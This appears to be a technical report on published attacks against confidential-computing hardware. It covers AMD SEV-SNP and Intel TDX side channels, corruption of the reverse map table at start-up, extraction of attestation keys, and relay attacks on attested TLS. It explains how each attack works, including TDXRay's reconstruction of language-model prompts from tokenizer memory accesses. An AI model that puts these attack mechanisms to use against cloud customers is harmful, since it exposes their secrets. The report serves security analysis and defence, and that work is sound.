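A running program keeps its return addresses and many temporary values in a part of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack. AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) flipped processor settings one at a time, watched for effects on a virtual machine, and found an undocumented setting that turns the stack engine on and off.

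The attack needs hyperthreading because the hypervisor changes the setting from one thread of a core while the virtual machine runs on the other. The two threads do not synchronise correctly, so the virtual machine's stack pointer shifts by an amount the attacker can choose. The program then reads the wrong values or returns to the wrong address. Zhang and colleagues recovered an RSA private key, bypassed the SSH password check and gained administrator rights in two ways.

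According to their paper, the flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 designs, which cover every generation of EPYC processor up to then. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of EPYC as unaffected, probably because they do not support SEV-SNP, even though they have the faulty circuit.

AMD released microcode fixes in July 2025, six months before it disclosed the flaw. It rated the severity as low (3.2 out of 10) under one version of the standard scale and medium (4.6) under a newer version. Both ratings assume no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of a private key.

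### Skyfall

Skyfall (CVE-2026-40671), which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026, reads the registers that SEV-ES was supposed to hide. Whenever the hypervisor restarts a paused virtual machine, the processor loads the saved registers into its cache, where they are unencrypted. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the hypervisor can deliberately make this restart fail, which causes the processor to skip its usual clean-up and leave some of the saved data behind.

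The attacker reads this data by exploiting a shortcut in AMD's caches. Data can sit in one of several places in the cache, and the processor guesses the right one from a short hash of the address, which different addresses can share. *SKYFALL* describes how the attacker chooses an address of their own whose hash matches that of the leftover data. The processor then briefly uses the leftover data before it has checked the full address. As in Foreshadow, the attacker can recover data from this transient execution.

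The researchers used Skyfall on EPYC server processors to recover register contents and a disk encryption key. To get the key, they changed the virtual machine's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not make this change but could use single-stepping to stop the virtual machine at the same point. Skyfall also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode updates and memory that the processor reserves for low-level system management.

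AMD had tried to stop this type of leak in 2025, but Skyfall exploited gaps in those fixes. AMD's new microcode is dated August 2026, and AMD planned to send updated firmware to server makers in November. Customers then had to wait for their server maker's update.

### Single-stepping on Intel TDX

Single-stepping had helped attackers against SGX, so Intel built a defence against it into TDX. The TDX module, Intel's software for managing the virtual machines, checks whether the host is interrupting a virtual machine too quickly. If so, it lets a random number of instructions run before it returns control to the host.

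The first version of this defence measured the time between interruptions to judge how fast they came. In TDXdown (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth defeated it by lowering the processor's clock speed, so that a single instruction took long enough for the interruptions to look normal. Intel responded by counting instructions instead of measuring time. Single-stepping shows the attacker exactly how a program is progressing and makes other leaks much easier to read, though it does not reveal secrets by itself.

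In 2025, *TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, defeated the new version of the defence. They found that all TDX virtual machines on a core shared the random number generator that set how many instructions would run. An attacker could start their own TDX virtual machine on the core, work out the generator's state and predict its next numbers. The researchers single-stepped with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, which was higher than without the defence.

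Each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so stepping through a million instructions takes about an hour. A program can notice such a delay. Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

### TDXRay

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used their tool, TDXRay, to reconstruct what people typed into a language model. TDXRay records which parts of its memory a TDX virtual machine uses, without single-stepping the machine.

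TDXRay combines two kinds of measurement. The first identifies which page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, the virtual machine is using. The TDX module lets the host block a page temporarily, which hosts need for tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another server. TDXRay blocks all the pages it is monitoring. When the virtual machine tries to use one, it stops and the module reports to the host which page it needed. TDXRay unblocks that page until the virtual machine moves on to another, building a list of pages in the order they were used.

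The second measurement narrows this down to 64 bytes. If the host tries to read a virtual machine's private memory, it gets only zeros, but the attempt disturbs the cache differently depending on whether the virtual machine recently used the same 64 bytes. The host can detect this by timing the read. It can also use a processor feature that groups several memory accesses into one transaction, which fails if the virtual machine had used the data. The transaction method is more reliable because it does not depend on precise timing.

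Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into short pieces, called tokens, and looks up a number for each one in a table. The table consists of thousands of short lists. A public formula determines which list a token belongs to, and the tokenizer goes through that list until it finds the token. In one example from the paper, the tokenizer is looking for "Hello". It reads the entry for "PAINT" first, then the one for "Hello", and stops. Anyone who knows where the entries are in memory can tell from the last one read that the token was "Hello". The vocabulary is usually public, even when the model's weights are secret.

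The attacker first has to find the table in the virtual machine's memory. Hornetz and colleagues did this by sending prompts of their own, such as one token repeated 10 times and then 20 times, and looking for pages whose use doubled. The table for Meta's Llama 3.2 model has 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages, and locating them took about six hours. The attacker has to repeat this only if the program restarts.

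Hornetz and colleagues then tried to recover 500 questions after watching the tokenizer process each one once. They used another language model to remove stray fragments from the result, and scored each recovered text against the original:

similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. A perfect copy scores 100 percent. Llama 3.2 averaged 91.5 percent, with 287 perfect copies, and Google's Gemma 3 averaged 94.2 percent, with 316.

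They also invented 500 personal profiles and looked for details that appeared word for word in the raw output. They recovered complete credit card details from 79.2 percent of the profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6 percent with Gemma 3. Tokenizing a question during the attack took 62 milliseconds on average with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3, so a user would hardly notice a delay.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The virtual machine had one processor core and ran a small test program that handled the prompts, and the accuracy figures apply only once the attacker has located the table. But the attack would also work if the model ran on a protected GPU, because tokenizers normally run on the main processor.

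The measurements worked on all three Intel processors in the study, the Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P. Hornetz and colleagues used the 6736P for the attack on prompts. In November 2025 they notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. Intel referred programmers to its guidance on writing software that resists such attacks.

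One such defence is a table that the tokenizer accesses in the same way whatever token it is looking for. In Hornetz and colleagues' tests, this made each lookup 52 to 369 times slower, but a lookup still took only microseconds, much less time than a model needs to answer. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defence. Intel could also let customers disable page blocking for virtual machines that never need it, but other leaks through the cache would remain.

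### Broken promises and excluded leaks

Some of these attacks defeated protections the vendor had promised, while others exploited leaks the vendor had excluded from its threat model.

| Attack | Tested on | What the host gained | Response | Promise broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVered | SEV | All memory | Page ownership checks in SEV-SNP | No, by AMD's account |
| CipherLeaks | SEV-ES | Private keys | Better register encryption in SEV-SNP | No, by AMD's account |
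| CacheWarp | SEV-ES, SEV-SNP | RSA key, SSH login, administrator rights | Microcode and firmware for SEV-SNP | Yes, for SEV-SNP |
| Heckler | SEV-SNP, TDX | Bypassed authentication | Changes to Linux | Disputed |
| WeSee | SEV-SNP | Connection keys, administrator rights | Changes to Linux | Disputed |
| StackWarp | SEV-SNP | RSA key, SSH login, administrator rights | Microcode or firmware | Yes |
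| Skyfall | SEV-SNP | Registers, disk encryption key | Microcode and firmware | Yes |
| TDXdown | TDX | Single-stepping | Improved defence | No |
| TDXRay | TDX | Prompts to a language model | Guidance for programmers | No |

Heckler and WeSee are disputed because SEV-SNP and TDX are supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor, but the faulty code was in Linux. A customer who ran an ordinary Linux system on a fully updated server was still vulnerable.

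Skyfall is a side channel in the broad sense, and vendors exclude many side channels from their security guarantees, but careful programming cannot prevent it because it reads the registers directly, whatever program is running. TDXRay, by contrast, works only if a program's memory accesses depend on its secrets. Intel's defence against single-stepping goes beyond what Intel promises, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes such measures as defence in depth.

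The table covers only some of the known flaws, so it does not show that TDX upholds its security guarantees better than SEV-SNP. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel had disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software.

A leak that the vendor excludes from its security guarantees can harm customers as much as a violation of those guarantees, and it is harder to check for. AMD's bulletin on StackWarp lists the minimum microcode versions that contain the fix, so the hospital can refuse to send its secret to a server whose attestation report shows an older version. Intel has issued no such fix for TDXRay, so the hospital cannot use a valid attestation to determine whether the host is watching its virtual machine's memory accesses.

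## How did attackers sabotage the start-up of AMD SEV-SNP?

SEV-SNP relies on the reverse map table to stop the hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. AMD's security processor writes this table before any confidential virtual machine starts, and all later protection depends on the table being written correctly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that interfere with how the security processor reads and writes memory. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior corrupt the table during start-up. BreakFAST and Staleus exploit related weaknesses once SEV-SNP is running.

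### A table that protects itself

The table has a 16-byte entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs a 16-gigabyte table. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) explain in *RMPocalypse* that this is far too large to keep on the processor chip, so AMD stores the table in ordinary memory and uses the table's own entries to protect it. The entries for the pages that hold the table make the hardware block the hypervisor from writing to those pages.

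Each page of the table holds 256 entries, and one page holds the entry that covers that page. An attacker who can change this entry can make the page writable and then rewrite its other entries. Those entries cover neighbouring pages of the table, so the attacker can make those pages writable too, and continue until the whole table is writable.

The table cannot protect itself before it exists, so its security depends on the order in which the server starts:

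1. The security processor runs first. It sets up the memory and starts one of the main processor cores.
2. That core runs the boot firmware, which configures the rest of the hardware and then starts the operating system and hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor sets aside memory for the table and asks the security processor to turn on SEV-SNP.
4. The security processor checks the settings of all the cores, blocks access to the table's memory and writes the table.
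5. It removes the block, and from then on the cores check the table whenever they write to memory.

### What an attacker does with the table

The security processor keeps a page of records on each confidential virtual machine, including the machine's measurement and a setting that controls whether the hypervisor may debug it. The security processor encrypts this page, but only the reverse map table keeps others from overwriting it.

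If debugging is on, the hypervisor can have the security processor decrypt any part of the virtual machine's memory. The hospital from the earlier example checks that debugging is off before it sends its secret, but an attacker can turn debugging on after that check. Without the encryption key, the attacker cannot choose what the records will say. But if they overwrite the encrypted block that contains the debug setting, the block decrypts to effectively random data, and debugging has an even chance of being on. The attacker repeats this until it works, which should take two attempts on average. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde needed an average of 1.97 attempts over 1,006 trials, and never more than 21. The whole process took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts.

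An attacker can also forge the measurement. They start an unmodified copy of the hospital's virtual machine, save its encrypted measurement, and paste that measurement into the records of a modified copy. The security processor then signs a report that describes the unmodified copy.

### RMPocalypse

According to AMD's source code, two barriers block the cores from writing to the table while the security processor writes it. The first should stop the cores from issuing such writes. The second, at the memory controller, discards any that reach it. Schlüter and Shinde found that only the second barrier was working.

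A core could therefore write to the table's addresses during start-up. The memory controller rejected the new value, so it stayed in the core's cache. After the security processor finished the table, it removed the barrier, and the cache wrote the new value to memory over the correct entry. The table's own protection was now on, but it did not stop writes already in the cache.

The researchers had first suspected that the security processor ignored the caches when it wrote to memory, because AMD's documentation warned that the caches must not hold unsaved data for the table at start-up. An experiment on an older processor indicated otherwise. They then made the core bypass its cache and write straight to the memory controller. The attack failed, so the barrier at the memory controller was working and the missing one had to be at the cores.

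The attack requires control of the hypervisor and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, a single 8-byte write. It worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three processor designs that support SEV-SNP. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD in February 2025, and AMD released fixes in October. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the severity as 6.0 out of 10.

### Infinity Fabric

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Its Data Fabric carries data between the cores, the memory, the security processor and attached devices, and its Control Fabric gives access to the settings of all these components.

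An address on the Data Fabric can refer to memory or to a device such as a network card. Routing rules determine where each request goes. The security processor sets the rules for memory, and the boot firmware sets those for devices, since the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has.

On an ordinary server, the owner trusts the boot firmware and the hypervisor, so letting them configure the network does no harm. SEV-SNP assumes that both are malicious, yet they can still change some of the routes and settings the security processor relies on. On their website XCA, the ETH Zurich researchers call attacks that exploit this contradiction "interconnect corruption attacks". The security processor can write the right data, but the server is unprotected if that data never reaches memory. RMPocalypse is not one of these attacks, because it does not change the network's configuration.

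### Fabricked

AMD had tried to prevent this. The rules for memory are write-protected, and Schlüter and colleagues could not change them at any stage. The boot firmware is also supposed to request that the security processor lock the rules for devices before the operating system starts. The researchers modified the firmware to skip this request. The security processor still turned on SEV-SNP, without checking that the device rules were locked.

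The researchers found that when a device rule and a memory rule covered the same address, the Data Fabric sent the cores' requests to memory and the security processor's requests to the device. Control over the device rules therefore mattered even though the security processor keeps the reverse map table in memory. The researchers could not tell whether this routing was a hardware bug or intended.

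The attackers then wrote a device rule that routed the table's addresses to a destination where no device responded, so the Data Fabric discarded everything the security processor wrote to the table. Start-up finished normally, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand.

The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the boot firmware. Many server motherboards reject firmware that the maker has not signed, which could stop an intruder who has only taken over the hypervisor. This check hinders a dishonest cloud company less, since cloud companies often use motherboards of their own design. Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 processor, because they had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 motherboard that accepted modified firmware.

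AMD released patches between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published a bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April 2026. The bulletin identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and rates it 5.9. AMD says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", but also lists new firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4. As with StackWarp, the rating assumes no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers could read a virtual machine's entire memory. The bulletin lists the minimum firmware versions that customers should look for in attestation reports.

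### BreakFAST

The Control Fabric includes sensitive settings, such as the memory encryption keys. AMD therefore gives each component a privilege level from 0 to 7. The security processor has level 0, the most privileged, and the hypervisor has level 7, the least privileged, so it can't change these settings.

BreakFAST makes the security processor change them on the hypervisor's behalf. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker who lacks a permission tricks a component that has it into using it. Some small units on the chip respond to a range of addresses that the hypervisor can move. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine of its own and moves a unit's range to overlap that machine's memory. It then requests a routine service from the security processor, such as moving one of the machine's pages. The security processor writes the data to what should be a memory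 address, but the write goes to the unit instead.

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, found an undocumented unit that works as a movable window onto the Control Fabric. They positioned the window with one redirected write and changed a setting through it with another. They used this to turn off the checks on attached devices. The reverse map table was still correct, but the hardware no longer checked it when a device accessed memory, so an attacker-controlled device could read and change protected pages.

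The attack requires only control of the hypervisor. It took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded, and XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) confirms that it works on Zen 4 and Zen 5. The security processor used its full privileges even for routine tasks that did not need them. If it had used lower privileges, the redirected writes would probably have failed, as the hypervisor's own attempts did. The researchers reported the flaw in September 2025 and published it in May 2026, and AMD issued an advisory.

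### Staleus

A core's cache often holds newer data than memory does, so when the security processor accesses memory, the hardware normally checks the caches for a newer copy first. In RMPocalypse, Schlüter and Shinde had wrongly suspected that such a check was missing. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) identified a setting that turns the check off, which the hypervisor could change at any time. AMD had not documented the setting for its server processors, but the researchers found it with the help of Linux code for AMD graphics chips from 2017, which also use Infinity Fabric.

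To exploit the flaw, the hypervisor writes to a page, leaves the data in the cache, and gives the security processor that page for storing a virtual machine's records. The security processor writes the records to memory without clearing the hypervisor's data from the cache. When the cache later copies that data to memory, the data overwrites the records.

The hypervisor also needs records that decrypt to something useful. Schlüter and Shinde obtained them by starting a virtual machine with debugging openly turned on and saving its encrypted records. The hypervisor could then reuse those records for the victim's virtual machine, even though no customer would have trusted the debugging machine with a secret. This always worked, without the trial and error that Fabricked needed.

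Staleus can also make a virtual machine lose its latest writes, as CacheWarp did. When the hypervisor instructs the security processor to move a page, the processor copies the older version from memory. The researchers used this to discard random numbers that Linux had just generated for a program. This left the program with the memory's previous contents, and any key made from them might be predictable.

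According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, the flaw affects fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors (Zen 4 and Zen 5), and an attacker must control the hypervisor. AMD describes the possible harm as lost updates and corrupted data. This understates the harm, since the researchers could read and write all of a virtual machine's memory.

### Mior

Mior, which became public in the same week of November 2026 as Skyfall, also attacks start-up. As in Fabricked, the researchers modified the boot firmware to leave the routes unlocked. They believed that the security processor checks its writes by reading them back, so they could not discard the writes and instead sent them to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. When the security processor read the values back, the card returned them, and start-up finished without errors. But part of the real table had never been filled in,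 including the entry that protects the table itself.

The Hacker News reports that the researchers then turned on debugging and read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also forged an attestation report. Both attacks worked even with AMD's optional ciphertext hiding turned on.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, and also needs a PCIe device, such as a graphics card. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, which is fair if the server already contains a suitable card. The researchers tested one processor, an EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but could not change the boot firmware on those machines.

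AMD's new firmware for the security processor is dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to send the complete update to server makers in December, so customers' servers may stay vulnerable for some time after the attack's publication.

| Attack | What went wrong | Control needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | A value left in a cache overwrote a table entry | Hypervisor | EPYC 7313 (Zen 3), 9124 (Zen 4), 9135 (Zen 5) |
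| Fabricked | The Data Fabric discarded writes to the table | Hypervisor, boot firmware | EPYC 9135 |
| BreakFAST | Writes went to the Control Fabric | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4), 9135 |
| Staleus | The security processor ignored newer data in the caches | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124, 9135 |
| Mior | Writes to the table went to a graphics card | Hypervisor, boot firmware, PCIe device | EPYC 9135 |

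### Can separate patches end these attacks?

XCA argues that Infinity Fabric has too many interdependent settings for anyone to test exhaustively or verify formally. It concludes that designers have to rethink such networks from the ground up.

Four interconnect corruption attacks were published within eight months. The researchers reported Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus to AMD in August and September 2025, before AMD had released a patch for any of them, so the quick succession is weak evidence that each patch left room for another attack. These attacks show that the design had several flaws at once, but they reveal little about how well the patches work.

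Mior is better evidence. It describes its flaw as separate from Fabricked and unrelated to the fix for it, and reports that the attack also worked on firmware from before that fix. Schlüter and colleagues had proposed two remedies for Fabricked. The security processor could check that the routes are locked, or AMD could make the Data Fabric apply the memory rules to the security processor's requests, as it already does to requests from the cores. They did not know whether changing the routing would require a new generation of processors. AMD's description of Fabricked mentions only the missing check. If AMD left the routing as it was, that would help explain why the Mior attack could redirect the security processor's writes again.

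A change to the routing might therefore stop Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior without a complete redesign. It would not stop Staleus, which doesn't redirect anything. To stop Staleus, AMD has to keep the hypervisor from changing the cache setting. Giersfeld and colleagues likewise treat patches for individual weaknesses as a stopgap and propose broader changes to SEV-SNP. The evidence supports their view that AMD should fix the shared weaknesses as well as blocking each attack, but XCA does not prove that the existing network is impossible to verify.

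It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to AMD. One research group found all four attacks, with the help of source code that AMD published. Schlüter and colleagues could not run similar experiments on Intel's processors because Intel does not publish how they route memory traffic. Intel TDX uses code signed by Intel to check how the boot firmware has configured the machine. A review by Google's Project Zero found no weakness to malicious boot firmware, but the reviewers complained that missing documentation and source code made TDX hard to assess.

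## What happens when attestation can be forged?

The firmware versions in an attestation report are only as reliable as the signature on it. An attacker who has a chip's attestation key can put any version number and any measurement in a report and sign it on an ordinary computer.

### Why one stolen key works far from the broken machine

An attacker can use such a key against customers who rely on other machines, as with the keys extracted from SGX with Foreshadow. Suppose the hospital rents a fully patched server from a careful cloud company. An attacker buys an old server of the same type, extracts its attestation key at home and redirects the hospital's network traffic, for example through a compromised router. The hospital then connects to the attacker's computer instead of the cloud company's server, and the attacker's computer returns a forged report and receives the decryption key.

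The hospital checks that the signature traces back to AMD, but this is true of signatures from every genuine AMD server chip. As Asad and colleagues describe, AMD uses its root key only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key then signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key. This certificate shows that AMD made the chip, but not who owns it or where it is. Nvidia's GPUs have a similar chain of signatures.

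Each AMD chip has its own key, so the hospital could in principle accept reports only from chips in its cloud company's data centres, but it would need a trustworthy list of those chips, which customers do not normally have.

### How vendors recover from a leak

Intel's recovery procedure for SGX gives updated machines new keys, so that customers can refuse the old ones. AMD could not do the same with the first versions of SEV, because each chip kept the same attestation key for life. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker could reinstall old firmware, exploit a known flaw in it and read the key. The attacker could then sign reports for any firmware version, including versions without the flaw.

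In SEV-SNP, the key changes with the firmware version. AMD's online service provides a certificate for each combination of physical chip and firmware, according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. The chip derives all these keys from one fused secret, the root seed. AMD uses a chain of hashes so that an attacker who takes over old firmware cannot work out the keys of newer firmware.

### AMD's hash chain with four versions

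A cryptographic hash is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. AMD's version numbers run from 0 to 255, and the root seed has 256 bits. A simplified example of the chain has only four versions and a seed of 37. Instead of using a real hash, it squares the number and keeps the last two digits.

| Firmware version | Value | Calculation | Versions it can sign for |
|---|---|---|---|
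| 4 | 37 | The root seed | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 69 | 37² = 1369 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 61 | 69² = 4761 | 2, 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 61² = 3721 | 1 |

When the server starts, permanent boot code on the chip reads the seed and checks the version of the firmware it is about to load. For version 2, it applies the hash twice, passes on the result, 61, and blocks access to the seed until the next restart.

Version 2 can square 61 and keep the last two digits to get 21, so it can also sign as version 1. To sign as version 3, it would have to find a number whose square ends in 61. There are four such two-digit numbers (19, 31, 69 and 81), which are easy to find by trial. With 256-bit values and a real hash, there are too many possibilities for anyone to search.

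Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 2 and learns 61. AMD releases version 3, and the hospital starts to require it. The attacker cannot calculate 69 from 61, so the stolen value no longer fools the hospital. Version 3 can still calculate the older values, but this doesn't help the attacker. AMD designed it this way so that machines can attest to an earlier version after a rollback.

An attacker who learns 37 can calculate the values for all four versions. AMD cannot recover by raising the version number, because the keys for future versions come from the same seed.

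AMD's actual design repeats this process for three layers of software: the security processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each layer has its own version number, and the result from one layer becomes the starting value for the next. Each result is also hashed once more before it is passed on, so that values from different layers cannot be confused.

### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

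Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC processor of the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. Researchers had obtained this seed before, but only with equipment attached to the motherboard. Shen and Qin used only software, in two stages they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the permanent boot code decrypts firmware. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and nobody had publicly shown that it was exploitable. The attack works only with outdated firmware, so the hash chain should have limited the damage to keys for outdated versions.

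BadFuse removes that limit. The chip stops software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but Shen and Qin discovered that it doesn't stop software from writing to them. They found two independent ways to obtain the seed by writing to the fuses. With the seed, an attacker can forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version.

The researchers tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors in a Tyan motherboard. An attacker needs administrator rights on the host and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that stores the firmware. The researchers rewrote the chip through the motherboard's management controller, without physical access. These powers correspond to the third and fourth of the five levels of access, and SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand both. An attacker who wants to forge reports can carry out the attack on a server they own.

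Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls it a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on MilanPI 1.0.0.3 or later firmware. The researchers reported BadFuse in April. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known flaw.

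AMD's answer is reasonable for MilanLaunchy alone, because a customer can reject reports from old firmware. It does not address the two attacks combined, because the attacker can install old firmware that Milan's boot code cannot block. Once the attacker has the seed, they can forge a report with whatever version the customer requires. The safest response for a customer is to reject all Milan processors, or to accept only individual chips that they have reason to trust. Rejecting all Milan processors is practical because AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family.

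Shen and Qin suggest that AMD add write protection for the fuses. AMD could also make each key depend on the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that malicious firmware would get the wrong key. However, AMD would then have to give up rollback support and could no longer release several builds under the same version number. Nobody can change the boot code in chips that AMD has already sold, so a new way of deriving keys would help only new processors.

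MilanLaunchy also affects people who do not use SEV-SNP, because someone who handles a server before delivery could install malicious firmware that still boots it normally. The same boot code is in AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors, which have no versioned keys. AMD advises their owners to turn on controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash chip, where available.

Another AMD bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), shows that customers cannot always tell from version numbers whether a machine has a fix. The bulletin covers a flaw that lets someone with physical access run code on the security processor of server chips from Milan to the current EPYC 9005 series. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but fixed the flaw. On Milan, the update left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so customers have to check a separate bit in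 the attestation report. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, the update did not give the chip a new attestation key, and a key stolen earlier would still work.

Intel also stores secrets in fuses. Unmitigated Risk reports that a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors in March 2026, and that Intel cannot patch this because the key is part of the hardware.

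### SGX.Fail and the months before recovery

Even when a vendor can replace its keys, doing so may take months. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, also known as SGX.Fail, examines how this delay affected two products that relied on SGX.

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps its transactions private. Every computer that helps run the network stores the same master key, the consensus seed, in an SGX enclave. Anyone with this key can decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

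The researchers bought a computer that was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, followed the public instructions for joining the network, and received a copy of the key in their own enclave. They extracted it with ÆPIC Leak, signed a message to prove they had held it, and then disposed of the key.

Researchers reported ÆPIC Leak to Intel in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel's attestation service kept accepting vulnerable machines after that, to give hardware makers time to distribute updates. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, three days after the SGX.Fail researchers confirmed that the flaw affected the network.

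For eight weeks while the attack was public, anyone could therefore have joined the network with a vulnerable computer. Joining required no expertise, and an attacker could extract the key months later without contacting the network again. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4 percent of the machines that had joined before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but this estimate omits attackers who hid their tracks. Nobody can tell whether someone else took the key. The attack threatened users' privacy more than their money because it did not let an attacker change the blockchain's records.

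Intel originally planned to start rejecting unpatched machines on 7 March 2023, seven months after publication. It then brought the start date forward to 29 November 2022, but planned to wait until January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Genkin and Garman give an even later date for enforcement, so either the new schedule slipped or they are referring to different machines.

Part of the delay occurs because computer makers have to include Intel's microcode fixes in their own firmware updates. For six common SGX flaws, *How Stuff Gets eXposed* found that makers took almost two months to release these updates. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others got one several months later or never.

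The second product was PowerDVD, whose makers had chosen to accept outdated machines. The researchers used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to extract attestation keys from a computer with a Core i7-6820HQ processor. They ran PowerDVD's enclave code outside SGX, where they could inspect it, and used the stolen keys to sign attestations for it. The online service accepted the attestations as genuine and sent the researchers the keys that protect ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs. Anyone with these keys could play the discs without SGX.

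Rejecting old attestation keys would have stopped PowerDVD's service from giving out more secrets, but the researchers would still have had the ones they already obtained. Secret Network's developers were working on a way to change the consensus seed, but a new seed would protect only future transactions.

### Attested TLS and the wrong machine

A customer also has to know that the computer they are connected to is the one the attestation report describes. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally identifies a server by a certificate that links its name to a cryptographic key. Attested TLS adds attestation to this process, and some designs send the attestation report instead of the certificate.

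*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that with these designs the customer learns what hardware and software is at the other end, but not whose server it is. This allows a diversion attack like the one on the hospital at the start of this section. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) notes that an attacker who controls the network needs the attestation key of just one machine, which can be anywhere in the world. Researchers have since carried out such attacks with keys extracted through the memory bus.

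SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also reports CVE-2026-33697, a separate flaw that allows a relay attack. The attacker needs the private key from the temporary key pair that the genuine virtual machine uses for its encrypted connections, but does not need an attestation key.

Suppose the attacker has that private key and intercepts the hospital's connection. The attacker forwards the hospital's random number to the genuine virtual machine, which returns a report containing a hash of the machine's public key. The attacker passes the report to the hospital and uses the stolen private key to finish setting up the connection. The report is authentic and recent, and it matches the key the hospital sees, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer.

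The designers of attested TLS had tried to prevent such attacks by including some value from the connection in the signed report, to bind the report to that connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways to do this during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up a TLS connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks.

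| | What the report includes | Where designers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random number from the customer's TLS handshake | No listed product |
| 2 | Random number the customer sends for attestation | No listed product |
| 3 | A value derived early in the handshake | No listed product |
| 4 | The server's public key | No listed product |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | No listed product |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI system, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
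| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 | A draft internet standard |

None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. The hospital in this report's first example uses method 6, because the attestation report includes the hospital's random number and a hash of the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake may never be enough by itself to tie the attestation report to the key that encrypts the customer's data.

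According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affects Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside TEEs, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Cocos AI later disclosed a simpler mistake in its software, which could accept an SEV-SNP report even if the field that should bind the report to the connection was empty.

The researchers first reported the relay flaw in October 2025, and other developers were still responding almost a year later. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project closed its vulnerable code in July 2026, and one draft standard was withdrawn the next day. Privasys, another affected developer, switched to a different method in September. Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable that month. SC Media identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users.

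The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus. Sardar and colleagues take this as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that, because AMD's rating understates the harm from Fabricked and TEE.fail has no score.

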